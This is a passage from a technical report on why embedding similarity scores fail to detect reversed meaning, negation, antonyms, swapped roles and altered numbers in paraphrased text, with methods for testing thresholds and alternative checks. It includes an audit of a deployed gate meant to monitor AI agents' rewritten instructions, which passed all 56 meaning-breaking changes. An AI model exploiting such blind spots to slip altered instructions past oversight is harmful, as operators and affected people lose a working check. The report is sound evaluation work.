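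As with the edited student essays, the score depends on wording and style as well as meaning. A score of 0.93 could therefore reflect a change of style or a missing "not", and a gate based on the score can't distinguish the two.

### Scores trained on human ratings

BLEURT learns from examples how much each difference between two texts should matter. Its developers trained a BERT model first on many artificial sentence pairs and then on human ratings from yearly competitions between translation systems (*BLEURT*, 2020). Given two texts, the model predicts the rating a person would give.

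In principle, such a model could learn to give reversals very low scores, but only from ratings of reversals, which may be rare in the output of competent translation systems. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) gives an example in which the improved version, BLEURT-20, still gave 0.67 to a negated copy of the reference sentence.

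### Why opposites get similar embeddings

Language models learn about words from the words that appear around them. "Denied" and "confirmed" both follow "the minister", both precede "the report", and both appear in stories about leaks and scandals. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) notes that embeddings learned this way capture relatedness rather than similarity of meaning, and opposites are closely related. Newer models also use the rest of the sentence, but it is identical whether the minister denied or confirmed the report.

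The human ratings that developers use to test embeddings add to the problem. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) describes the usual scale, on which 0 means that two texts are on different topics, 0.2 that they share a topic but are not equivalent, 0.6 that they are roughly equivalent but differ in something important, and 1 that they are completely equivalent. The scale has no obvious place for "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white", which differ only in that one negates the other. A model can do well on such a test by recognising topics.

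This behaviour makes sense for a search engine, because someone looking for articles about the minister's denial probably also wants the one saying he later confirmed the report.

The embeddings don't ignore negation altogether. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured what happens when one puts "not" before a concept in models that match texts with images. The embedding moved in a fairly consistent direction, by about 31% of its length. The paper concludes that the information is present and that the failure lies in how the similarity score uses it. A short calculation shows why. For two embeddings of length 1 that lie a distance d apart,

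cos = 1 − d² / 2

so d = 0.31 gives a cosine of 0.95. A clearly measurable shift still leaves a score that most people would read as "nearly the same".

### Negation and antonyms

In *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain*, Blagec, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained several embedding models on 1.7 million articles. Their best single model reached a correlation of 0.82 with experts' similarity ratings on 100 sentence pairs. The researchers then negated some of the sentences or replaced a word with its opposite. All six models they tested gave these contradictory pairs a higher average cosine than pairs the experts had rated as highly similar. One model averaged 0.71 for the 11 similar pairs, 0.97 for the 13 negated pairs and 0.98 for the 7 antonym pairs. The groups are too small for the exact numbers to mean much, but the results show that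 a model can correlate well with human ratings and still score contradictory sentences as highly similar.

Results from larger tests on newer models are less extreme. Cao took sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, used a program to make a negated copy of each first sentence, and tested whether the original scored as more similar to its paraphrase or to the negated copy. Across eight widely used embedding models, the paraphrase scored higher in 77% of cases on average. When the second sentence was only roughly similar, with a human rating between 0.6 and 0.8, the negated copy scored higher slightly more than half the time.

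One pair was "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Eight of the nine models in this example scored the negated sentence higher than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both 0.95.

Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, separated the types of error. Their program converts a sentence into a diagram of who does what to whom, makes one change to the diagram and turns it back into a sentence. From "But you need to get somebody like Warren to do it", for example, it produced the version with "don't need". The researchers kept only changed sentences that another model confidently classed as contradictions, which left about 13,000 examples. Two people checked 200 of them and agreed that nearly all had a different meaning. The table gives the share of cases in which the changed sentence scored at least as high as a genuine paraphrase,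 across 29 embedding models:

| Change | False sentence scored at least as high |
|---|---|
| Word replaced by its opposite | 31.0% |
| Negation | 29.2% |
| Roles swapped | 20.8% |
| Detail removed | 10.3% |
| Word replaced by a broader term | 8.7% |

The most dangerous changes for a publisher are at the top. Models also differed widely, and a general leaderboard was a poor guide to which ones did well. The model that led its size class on one popular leaderboard came about 20th of 29.

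Similarity scores also did worse when paraphrases changed more of the source's wording. Li and colleagues used two collections of paraphrases, one that kept most of the source's words and one that changed more than half of them. On a combined measure of how well a model separated paraphrases from false sentences, where 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.95 on the first collection and 0.80 on the second. Shen and colleagues similarly found that the scores they tested agreed least with human ratings on the quarter of paraphrases that differed most from their sources. Similarity scores are therefore least reliable for pipelines meant to produce new wording.

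Two studies from 2026 suggest that the weakness persists. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* used the SONAR embedding model to compare a long sentence saying that funding "may be available" with one saying that it "may very well be available". Their cosine similarity was 0.96, and negating one of the sentences raised it to 0.98. *The Sound of Absence* tested two models that match descriptions with sound recordings. In both, a negated description was at least as close to its affirmative version as to its own paraphrase. In the newer model, negating a description changed the embedding only about 12% as much as naming a different sound did.

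Some evidence also favours the scores. In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) took good English translations of 1,000 sentences and introduced one error at a time, of 35 types. One error changed "pain" to "pleasure" in "unable to relieve the pain with medication". They then checked whether 14 scores ranked the correct version above the damaged one. Scores based on language models did this far better than those based on word overlap.

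This result is consistent with the other findings because DEMETR is an easier test. The two versions in each DEMETR pair differ in a single place, so a score passes if the error lowers it at all. A gate compares each rewrite's score with a fixed threshold, so a reversal has to score lower than faithful rewrites of other sentences, even those with completely different wording. If the reversal "confirmed" lowers the score slightly, but the faithful rewrite "According to the minister, the story was false" lowers it more, no threshold can reject the first and accept the second.

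### Swapped roles

The table's 20.8% for swapped roles is lower than the figure for negation, but it is still about one false sentence in five. Real systems also swap roles. *A Dynamic, Interpreted CheckList for Meaning-oriented NLG Metric Evaluation* (Zeidler, Opitz and Frank, 2022) gives an example from a program that generates sentences from diagrams of their meaning. Given the diagram for "The planet was inhabited by a conceited man", the program produced a sentence in which the planet inhabits the man.

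Zeidler and colleagues consider BERTScore poorly equipped for such cases because it mainly measures the meaning of individual words and captures word order badly. Its matching step ignores position. Every word in the swapped sentence has a match in the original, so the score can fall only because context changes the token embeddings. Zhang and colleagues expected this effect to be noticeable when "A because B" becomes "B because A". The swap probably lowers the score somewhat, but that doesn't help a gate if ordinary synonyms lower it more.

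### Names and numbers

A wrong name or number usually leaves the topic of a sentence unchanged, so similarity scores are likely to handle it badly. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested this with COMET, a score that, like BLEURT, learns from human ratings of translations. They generated 100 translations of each sentence, between German and English, and used COMET to choose the one most similar to all the others. One chosen translation said that a musician had left his band in 1980 instead of 1970, although most of the candidates had the right year.

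When BLEU was used to select among candidates, 4.4% of the numbers were wrong. When COMET was used on the same candidates, the figure was 7.2% with one version and 16.6% with another, so the difference came from the score. This matters for pipelines that generate several rewrites and publish the one with the highest score. If the score hardly reacts to a type of error, the selection won't remove it and may even favour a candidate that contains it.

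The researchers also measured how far single changes lowered COMET's score. These are the results for translations into English, compared with human reference translations:

| Replaced item | Drop in score |
|---|---|
| one digit of a number | 0.04 |
| a whole number | 0.11 |
| a whole name | 0.21 |
| a whole ordinary noun | 0.50 |

Replacing a noun therefore lowered the score more than four times as much as replacing a number. In *DEMETR*, Karpinska and colleagues also found that some scores did not reliably distinguish minor faults, such as a repeated word, from serious ones, such as a wrong number. A version of COMET that compares a translation directly with its source was more sensitive to misspellings than to a replaced name.

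Recent embedding models are not much better with numbers. For *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gave an investor a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. Thirteen models, including Qwen3-Embedding-8B, placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The best result was 74%, for numbers such as 0.8, and the average for four-digit numbers was exactly 50%.

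To choose the right answer in this test, a model must represent that 20 is more than 15, but to notice an altered figure, a gate only needs to distinguish 20 from 5. The result shows that these embeddings represent quantities poorly, but it doesn't directly estimate how many changed numbers a gate would miss. A later section covers the simpler method of comparing the numbers themselves.

### Scores that also reward new wording

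An ordinary similarity score has an awkward property for paraphrasing, since it gives the highest mark to a copy of the source. Some researchers therefore built scores that reward closeness and new wording together. Shen and colleagues proposed one called ParaScore. The version that needs only the source is

ParaScore = BERTScore + ω × novelty

where ω sets how much new wording counts. Novelty depends on d, the edit distance between the two texts divided by the text length:

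novelty = d × 1.35 / 0.35 − 1, if d is 0.35 or less

novelty = 0.35, if d is more than 0.35

A perfect copy gets −1. The reward stops growing at 0.35 because, in the human ratings the researchers analysed, more new wording improved a paraphrase only up to about that point.

The novelty term does not measure truth. Changing "denied" to "rejected" takes five edits in a sentence of 32 characters, so d is 0.16 and novelty is −0.40. Changing it to "confirmed" takes five edits in 33 characters, which gives 0.15 and −0.42. The synonym and the reversal get almost the same novelty score, and both lose points for being too close to the source. Above the cap, all rewrites get the same novelty reward, so only BERTScore determines their order.

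A developer who selects rewrites with such a score can also end up choosing new wording over accuracy. Suppose ω is 0.1 and a careful rewrite has a BERTScore of 0.97 and a novelty of −0.40. A looser rewrite that drops a "may" has a BERTScore of 0.93 and the full novelty of 0.35. The careful rewrite gets 0.93 in total and the looser one gets 0.965. The score would put models at a disadvantage if they keep hedges partly by rewriting less, as gpt-5.4-nano seemed to do in the experiments on certainty.

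ParaScore's measured advantage comes mainly from detecting unchanged copies. On the tweets, the version without a reference text correlated with human ratings at 0.492, compared with 0.491 for plain BERTScore. After the researchers added unchanged copies of the sources and rated them zero, ParaScore's correlation was 0.496 and BERTScore's was 0.316. ParaScore can show whether a pipeline rewords at all, but operators should apply it only to rewrites that have already passed a separate meaning check.

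### Negation-aware training and other repairs

Anschütz and colleagues trained two models to react to negation. They collected about 69,000 sentence pairs, half of them paraphrases and half negations or similar contradictions, and added 9,000 human-rated translations so that the models would not forget other errors. NegBLEURT is a small BLEURT model trained on this mixture. NegMPNet is a version of MPNet, a common embedding model, trained on the negation data. The table shows how strongly each model's score reacted to some of the errors in the *DEMETR* collection, with higher numbers for larger drops:

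| Error | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT | MPNet | NegMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Antonym | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Wrong name | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Wrong number | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Misspelled word | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Shuffled words | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.81 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 1.03 |

The gains on negation are large, and sensitivity to antonyms grew about threefold or more. Wrong numbers still barely affect the scores, and NegBLEURT is three times as sensitive to a misspelling as to a wrong number. The last row shows that all four models detect well when a rewrite is about something else entirely.

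The side effects are easiest to see in NegMPNet, because the table also includes the model it started from. Its sensitivity to a wrong name fell from 0.12 to 0.04. Its average score on a broad set of standard tasks fell from 58.8 to 57.2, as it lost 7 points in search and gained almost 6 in classification. NegBLEURT's insensitivity to shuffled words may have a different cause. It started from a much smaller model than BLEURT-20, and that model was already insensitive to word order.

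Cao leaves the embedding model unchanged and alters only the comparison. A cosine is a sum with one term for each position in the embedding, so one can measure which positions tend to separate paraphrases from negations. If v̄ₖ is the average contribution of position k to the difference cos(source, paraphrase) − cos(source, negation), rescaled so that the largest is 1, its weight is

wₖ = exp(a × v̄ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(a × v̄ⱼ)

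The setting *a* controls how much the helpful positions outweigh the others. This fits the finding that information about negation is present but has little influence on ordinary cosine similarity.

On the test with simple negations, the weights raised the average accuracy of the eight models from 77% to 82%, while the correlation with human similarity ratings fell by only about one percentage point. On a harder test, which combined negations with antonyms and offered three possible answers, weights learned from just 200 examples raised the average from 59% to 74%. The best model, which has seven billion parameters, improved from 82% to 87%, so it still chose a sentence with the wrong meaning about one time in eight. The operator can keep the original embeddings for search and use the weights only when checking rewrites, which avoids the losses that NegMPNet showed.

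*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trained an embedding model on examples of hedging as well as negation, so the model may also catch changes in certainty. To make COMET more sensitive to wrong names and numbers, Amrhein and Sennrich retrained it with about 61,000 artificial errors among 640,000 real examples. Its agreement with human judgments of whole systems hardly changed. The match between numbers in the German source and in the English translation chosen with COMET rose from 90.3% to 92.7%, still below the 93.9% with BLEU. The retrained score was also still weak at detecting a single changed digit, such as when a dose of 20 milligrams becomes 80.

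## How to test a similarity threshold before relying on it

Before using a similarity gate to choose which rewrites to publish, the operator should test whether it can reject a false one. Published results for other systems are a poor guide, because the same threshold is much stricter with some embedding models than with others. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, ran six common models on the same 1,379 sentence pairs. A threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with one model and 84.5% with another, while human raters put 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher. The test therefore has to use the pipeline's own model and threshold.

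### Write four variants of each source

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) uses a test that an operator can copy. For each source sentence, the tester writes four variants, one for each combination of same or opposite meaning with close or distant wording. The invented set below uses the source sentence "The court rejected the mayor's appeal". The number after each variant is its word overlap with the source, measured as the Jaccard coefficient for single words.

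| | Same meaning | Opposite meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Close wording | The court dismissed the mayor's appeal. (0.67) | The court upheld the mayor's appeal. (0.67) |
| Distant wording | Judges found against the city leader, who had challenged an earlier ruling. (0.06) | Judges found in favour of the city leader, who had challenged an earlier ruling. (0.06) |

The two variants in each row overlap with the source equally, so the amount of shared wording cannot explain a difference between their scores.

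The reversal in distant wording is easy to forget, because people who reverse a sentence usually change one word and leave the rest. Automatic rewriting can change meaning and wording together, and such errors may be harder to catch. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one false detail in each of 80 passages, for example by changing "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Four language models then judged whether each passage still meant the same as its source. When one of these models had first reworded everything except the altered sentence, the share of false passages that the judges approved rose by 23 to 60 percentage points. The rewording may have introduced further errors, but those should have made approval less likely. The four variants are therefore worth using to test other kinds of check too.

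The tester should adjust the wording until the overlaps match, and only then run the embedding model. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to keep the sentences that give the expected result. Matching by eye is unreliable. Frias's first handwritten collection had an average overlap of 0.72 in one group and 0.52 in the group that should have matched it, so Frias had a language model generate a new collection.

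The "opposite" variants should cover every kind of harmful change the pipeline could make, including altered numbers and weakened obligations. Zeidler and colleagues, for example, grouped their 939 sentence pairs under 11 types of change. The tester should record the type of each variant, because a single average can hide a serious weakness. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that two recent embedding models almost always detected a swapped name or other entity, but did much worse when only a colour, a size or the relation between two things had changed.

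### How wording gets mistaken for meaning

Someone who tests a gate without this design will probably write a negated copy and a free paraphrase of each source, then check which scores higher. In Frias's material, reversals written this way had an average overlap of about 0.72 with the source, and full restatements about 0.06. A program that only counted shared words would rank every reversal above every paraphrase. If an embedding model gives the same result, the tester cannot tell whether its scores are unaffected by the change in meaning or are affected by it, but less than by the new wording.

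*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) reports this comparison for 875 opinions from surveys and online discussions. One participant had written that something "should be legal" because religion has no place in politics. A copy changed to say that it should be "illegal" because religion does have a place in politics scored 0.87 against the original, while a paraphrase that kept the opinion scored 0.82. Four embedding models ranked the paraphrase above the changed copy in only 6% to 48% of cases. These figures are a reason to distrust a similarity threshold on such texts, but they don't measure how well the models represent opinions.

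A similarity threshold will look better than it is if the tester compares paraphrases that keep most of the original wording with reversals of meaning that keep little of it. Even a program that only counts shared words gets a perfect result on that test.

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) provides 108,463 sentence pairs that can help test a threshold. All the pairs have high word overlap, but only some have the same meaning. For example, "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but describe opposite journeys. One program made pairs by rearranging the words of a sentence and keeping the result if a language model scored it as fluent enough. Another translated sentences into German and back, which mostly produced true paraphrases. Five people judged each pair, and the dataset includes only pairs on which at least four agreed.

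*PAWS* showed that models had learned to treat sentences with the same words as paraphrases. A BERT model trained on pairs of questions from the website Quora classified 90.5% of new Quora pairs correctly, but only 33.5% of the *PAWS* pairs made from Quora questions. In the original training data, pairs with identical words usually did mean the same thing. After Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 of their own pairs to the training data, the model's accuracy on the *PAWS* pairs rose to 85.0%. A simpler model that used only words and pairs of neighbouring words improved from 29% to 30%.

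*PAWS* covers only sentence pairs with close wording. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) looks for paraphrases that share as few words as possible, which adds pairs with the same meaning but different wording. Combining the two collections would still not give a fair test, because their sentences come from different sources. The tester needs four variants of the same sentence: two with close wording and two with different wording, with one of each pair keeping the meaning and the other changing it.

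### Compute AUROC within each level of overlap

AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen good case above a randomly chosen bad one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the score tends to rank the cases the wrong way round. To calculate it, the tester compares every faithful variant with every false one:

AUROC = (comparisons in which the faithful variant scores higher + half of the ties) / all comparisons

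Suppose that a test has three sources and the embedding model gives these invented scores:

| Wording | Same meaning | Opposite meaning | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.97, 0.95, 0.92 | 0.96, 0.93, 0.90 | 6/9 ≈ 0.67 |
| Distant | 0.81, 0.78, 0.74 | 0.79, 0.72, 0.66 | 7/9 ≈ 0.78 |

In the close row, 0.97 is higher than all three reversals, 0.95 is higher than two and 0.92 is higher than one, so the faithful rewrite scores higher in six of the nine comparisons. The average of the two rows is 0.72, so the model has some ability to tell faithful rewrites from false ones.

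With the same twelve scores, comparing distant paraphrases with close reversals gives an AUROC of 0/9, and comparing close paraphrases with distant reversals gives 9/9. The tester could report 0, 0.72 or 1 for the same model, depending only on which variants they compared.

A gate can have a reasonable AUROC and still work badly. With a threshold of 0.85, this gate would accept all six variants in close wording and reject all six in distant wording, whatever they mean. The tester should therefore also calculate balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful rewrites the gate accepts and the share of false ones it rejects. Here both shares are one half, so balanced accuracy is 0.5, the score expected from random guessing.

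### A deployed gate that approved every change

Frias ran this kind of audit on a gate already in use in a system of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. The gate was meant to catch rewritten instructions that had drifted from the original, and it raised an alarm when the cosine similarity between the two fell below 0.60.

The audit used 56 changes that broke the meaning of an instruction, and the gate caught none of them. Their scores ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997, so none came near the threshold. One instruction began "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness". Changing "withhold" to "administer" gave a score of 0.9608, so the gate approved giving the drug to people who should not have it.

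The gate also passed all 15 faithful rewrites in the audit, so it passed every text it received. A higher threshold would have helped very little. Even when Frias chose the best threshold after seeing the scores, balanced accuracy was only 0.573 on the first collection of instructions and 0.550 on the second.

Results for the main types of change were as follows:

| Change | AUROC, first collection | AUROC, second collection |
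|---|---|---|
| Weakened obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Altered quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted condition or restriction | 0.480 | 0.467 |

In the first collection, every instruction with a weakened obligation scored higher than every faithful rewrite. Changing "must" to "should" or changing one digit leaves nearly all the wording in place. Negation gave results close to guessing, so a test that covered only negation would have made the gate look better than it was. The 56 changes were divided among several types, so each figure is based on few examples. The order of the top two rows could easily be due to chance, but both are far below negation in both collections.

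A paraphrasing pipeline can change "must" to "should". If it does this in a safety notice that says tenants must leave a building, some tenants may stay.

The audit also helps explain how such gates get into use. Frias examined the test suites of four software components that compare texts by embedding. None included a test of two texts with shared wording but different requests.

### What the better embedding models can do

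Real inputs mix wording with meaning, so the 0 of 56 result does not show how much an embedding can represent. To find out, Frias tested nine configurations of seven embedding models with the four-variant design. One task tested whether two hypotheses were the same, and the other tested whether a rewrite kept a restriction. Each task had ten sources, which gave 40 pairs.

Comparing close reversals with distant paraphrases gave an AUROC of exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, and at most 0.04 in the rest. When overlap was held equal, the same configurations scored between 0.44 and 0.82. The deployed configuration was at chance, scoring 0.54 on one task and 0.44 on the other.

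The two strongest configurations did much better, reaching an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90 across the two tasks when Frias compared complete reversals with paraphrases that had the same high overlap. One of the two came from the BGE family of models. Another BGE model had ranked only 6.3% of the opinions correctly in the comparison by Blair and colleagues. The exact models and texts may differ, but the contrast shows how much a test's design can affect its result.

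Frias also mistook an effect of word overlap for an effect of meaning. In an early analysis, reversing a sentence's meaning moved its embedding less than restating it did in all 180 comparisons, which Frias took as proof that embeddings do not capture meaning. But the reversals shared most of their words with the source, and the restatements shared almost none. Frias withdrew the claim after a comparison with equal overlap, in which reversals moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 cases.

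Training data probably explain much of the difference between models. In *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023) made small changes to 1,000 sentences and compared how the similarity scores of 60 models responded. Negating a sentence hardly changed the scores of models trained only on questions and answers, perhaps because a negated answer still answers the question. It strongly affected the scores of most models trained on paraphrase collections that included contradictions. When contradictory and similar logic-based pairs made up only 0.24% of a much larger training set, most models rated a negated sentence as closer to the original than a version with one word replaced by a synonym. Before testing a model, an operator can check whether its training data include contradictory pairs.

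### Why a better threshold is not enough

Even with a good embedding model, the best threshold depends on how much the text has been reworded. In Frias's test, the best thresholds for close and distant wording typically differed by 0.26, and in one case by 0.56. Frias also tried five thresholds, from 0.30 to 0.95, that were found in existing software or recommended by vendors. Their balanced accuracy had a median of 0.525 across all configurations and both tasks, and never exceeded 0.70.

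A higher threshold rejects more errors, but also much of the good output. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) measured this in a system that reuses a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one. On one set of questions, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.99 cut the error rate from 11.4% to 2.7%, but the share of questions that could be given a stored answer fell from 99.7% to 36.1%. In a paraphrasing pipeline, the good rewrites lost would mostly be those whose wording differs most from the original, which are the ones the operator wants.

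Tacheny proposes converting each model's cosine to the scale of human similarity ratings, which makes thresholds easier to transfer between models. At a threshold of 0.8, 79% to 86% of the accepted pairs were truly similar after conversion, depending on the model, compared with 29% to 73% before. But like the rescaling of BERTScore, the conversion never reverses the order of two pairs, so it cannot correct a wrong ranking.

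### Repairs that failed on new text

Frias wrote down predictions for two of the three repairs before testing them. The results for the third come from an earlier test. All three had to work on both collections of instructions from the audit, the second of which came from a separate writing session with no access to the code or the other texts. In the table, 0.5 is chance performance.

| Repair | First collection | Second collection |
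|---|---|---|
| Replace the embedding model with the one that did best in the four-variant test | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Combine cosine similarity with word overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Use a model that judges whether one text follows from the other | 0.831 | 0.533 |

Replacing the model failed because the audit's false instructions still had more of the source's wording than the faithful rewrites did.

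The combined score was meant to correct for this by giving a high cosine less weight when overlap was also high. Frias predicted that it would pass. In the first collection, overlap averaged 0.33 for the faithful rewrites and about 0.65 for the false ones, so treating high overlap as suspicious worked fairly well. In the second, the overlap of the faithful rewrites ranged from 0.06 to 0.79, and the score did barely better than guessing. A team that had tested the score only on its own texts would have started using it.

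The result for the third repair is uncertain because the second collection had only 30 false rewrites and 10 faithful ones. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so such a model might have some value, but its score of 0.831 on familiar text is no evidence that it will do as well on other text.

The operator should ask someone who did not build the gate to write part of the test, preferably using a different kind of source text from the builder's. If the gate does well only on the builder's examples, it is not ready.

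### How far the audit's numbers reach

Frias used only ten pairs for each combination of meaning and wording, one annotator and one deployed system. The texts were short software and clinical instructions generated by one language model under one operator. The second collection came from an isolated session rather than from an independent person. A news pipeline could give different results.

The finding about the deployed gate is the most certain. If the 56 changes were a random sample of such errors, the gate's true detection rate would very probably be below about 5%. The results for the best models are less precise. The highest AUROC, 0.90, has a 95% confidence interval from 0.73 to 1.00.

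An operator can get a clearer answer by testing more sources. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.20 with ten faithful and ten false variants, and about 0.06 with 100 of each. A test with 100 sources requires 400 short sentences. A language model can draft them, but a person has to check that each one has the intended meaning.

### What a similarity gate can still do

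A similarity threshold is useful for catching output that has little to do with the source. Translation systems occasionally produce such text, such as a sentence about friendly staff in place of one about the view from a window. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) tested several methods on 3,415 German-to-English translations. The similarity between the embeddings of source and translation picked out completely unrelated output with an AUROC of 0.985, but missed most of the smaller translation errors.

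In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) found the same limit with a combination of embedding, entailment and word-level scores, set to catch about 95% of wrong answers. The method flagged no correct answers when the wrong ones came from other questions, but it flagged every correct answer when ChatGPT had written plausible wrong ones.

A similarity threshold can also reasonably be used to catch truncated output. When Belem and colleagues prepared test sentences for their work on certainty, they removed those with low cosine similarity to the original because many seemed incomplete. They had deliberately made the sentences more or less certain than their sources, yet the median similarity was still close to 1. The score could therefore help remove broken text, but it was barely sensitive to the changes in certainty that the researchers wanted to study.

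In *HalOmi*, a study of 18 translation directions, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) found that similarity scores were generally worse at detecting omissions than unrelated text. The scores detected omissions fairly well in widely used languages, but less well in languages with little training data. A long article that stops two paragraphs early may still have a high similarity score, so a pipeline should also compare the lengths of source and rewrite and check that the last sentence is complete. Both checks take little computation.

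For these jobs, the threshold can be low. The operator can score three groups of texts: faithful rewrites that change much of the wording, rewrites paired with the wrong source, and rewrites cut off halfway. A suitable threshold accepts nearly all of the first group and rejects as much of the other two as possible.

*Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) describes a system that uses similarity in this limited way, as a "necessary but insufficient pre-filter" for reusing answers to questions about company data. In a test with 200 questions, 146 should not have received a stored answer. All 146 passed the similarity threshold, including some in which negation reversed the meaning, but later checks rejected them all. The threshold also blocked seven of the 54 questions that should have received a stored answer, and the only consequence was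 the time needed to answer them afresh.

A paraphrasing pipeline can generate rejected rewrites again from the source. Its records should label accepted rewrites "on topic" rather than "meaning preserved", because an editor who sees the second label may not check whether a dose has changed.

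## Checks that compare names, numbers, claims and tone

A rewrite that passes a similarity gate is probably about the right subject, but it may still contain a wrong name, a missing "may" or an insult. The five checks below look for such errors directly. Comparing details by rule costs almost nothing, while the checks that use a language model need at least one call per text. An invented sentence from an obituary, with three faulty rewrites, shows how they differ:

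- **Source:** "Ruth Calder, dead at 81, taught Leo Marsh to box and may have saved his life in the 1974 flood."
- **Insult:** "Ruth Calder, useless at 81, taught Leo Marsh to box and may have saved his life in the 1974 flood."
- **Certainty distortion:** "Ruth Calder, who has died at 81, taught Leo Marsh boxing and saved his life in the 1974 flood."
- **Swapped roles:** "Ruth Calder, who has died at 81, learned boxing from Leo Marsh and may have saved his life in the 1974 flood."

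### Compare the details by rule

A program can list the names, numbers, units, dates, negations and words such as "may" and "must" in both texts, and then compare the lists:

missing = items in the source that are not in the rewrite

new = items in the rewrite that are not in the source

New items are usually more suspicious than missing ones, because a paraphrase may leave out a detail but rarely needs to add a name or a figure. The program has to put the items in a standard form before comparing them, so that "two" matches "2" and "Calder" matches "Ruth Calder". It should also keep each number with its unit and the thing it measures. In the lorry driver's story, for example, the figure 50,000 stayed the same while its currency and meaning changed.

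Names are worth checking first because similarity scores handle them badly. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) planted errors in human reference translations and tested whether five automatic scores then rated a machine translation higher against the damaged reference than against the correct one. This happened in 2% to 7% of cases when the error was an added or removed negation, and in 23% to 98% when it was a replaced name. The highest figures are odd, because a score that ignored names would not be consistently higher when the name was wrong. The exact rates are therefore doubtful, but comparing names directly avoids the problem whatever its cause.

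Negations are a little harder to find. Anschütz and colleagues built a tool that uses a grammar parser and treats a sentence as negated if the parser labels any word in it as a negation, so it recognises "never" as well as "not". A difference in negation between the two texts may indicate a change in meaning, but it doesn't prove one. For example, "The mayor did not accept the gift" can correctly become "The mayor declined the gift", which contains no negation word.

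Word lists also work well for "must", "should" and "may". They would find a change from "must" to "should", the type of error the gate in Frias's audit handled worst. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found a list more effective than instructions. They asked a language model to lengthen sentences without changing their claims, but it kept adding phrases such as "as is well known", which do change a claim. In 31 of the 46 sentences in the first batch, most annotators thought the padding had changed the strength of the claim. Three revisions of the prompt failed to stop the padding. They then had a program check every sentence against a fixed list of such phrases, and the number fell to 5 of 46.

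A list of hedging words fails when a paraphrase changes the certainty but still uses a hedge. In an example from Belem and colleagues, a radiology report called a cloudy area in the lung "concerning for pneumonia", and a model's simplified version changed this to "a strong likelihood" of pneumonia. A program that counts "likelihood" as a hedge could score the rewrite as more cautious.

Rules also don't check how the details relate to each other. The obituary rewrite with swapped roles has the same names, numbers and "may" as the source, so it passes.

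### Test entailment in both directions

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An entailment classifier is a model that takes two texts in a fixed order and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. It is usually much smaller than a modern language model, so it takes little compute to run.

For a paraphrase, the operator should run it twice, once from source to rewrite and once from rewrite to source:

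| Does the source entail the rewrite? | Does the rewrite entail the source? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The meaning is the same |
| No | Yes | The rewrite added something or made a claim stronger |
| Yes | No | The rewrite left something out or made a claim weaker |
| No | No | The rewrite reversed or replaced a claim, or both added and omitted something |

If a rewrite adds a detail, the source does not entail the rewrite, because the source could be true and the added detail false. If the rewrite omits a detail, it does not entail the source. A change in certainty also breaks entailment in one direction. "Calder saved his life" entails "Calder may have saved his life", but not the reverse.

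Checks designed for summaries often test only whether the source entails the summary, since a summary is supposed to leave things out. This one-way test can miss dangerous changes in a paraphrase. For example, it would accept changing a label from "contains nuts" to "may contain nuts", because the first statement entails the second.

Most classifiers learned from pairs of single sentences and do worse on whole articles. SummaC, a method from 2022, therefore compares every sentence of a summary with every sentence of the document. If E(s, r) is the probability that source sentence s entails rewrite sentence r, the simplest version of the score is

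score = average over all r of the highest E(s, r)

Swapping the two texts gives a score for omissions. A version of SummaC trained to combine the probabilities reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six collections of summaries. This is well above chance but too low to rely on the method alone when deciding what to publish.

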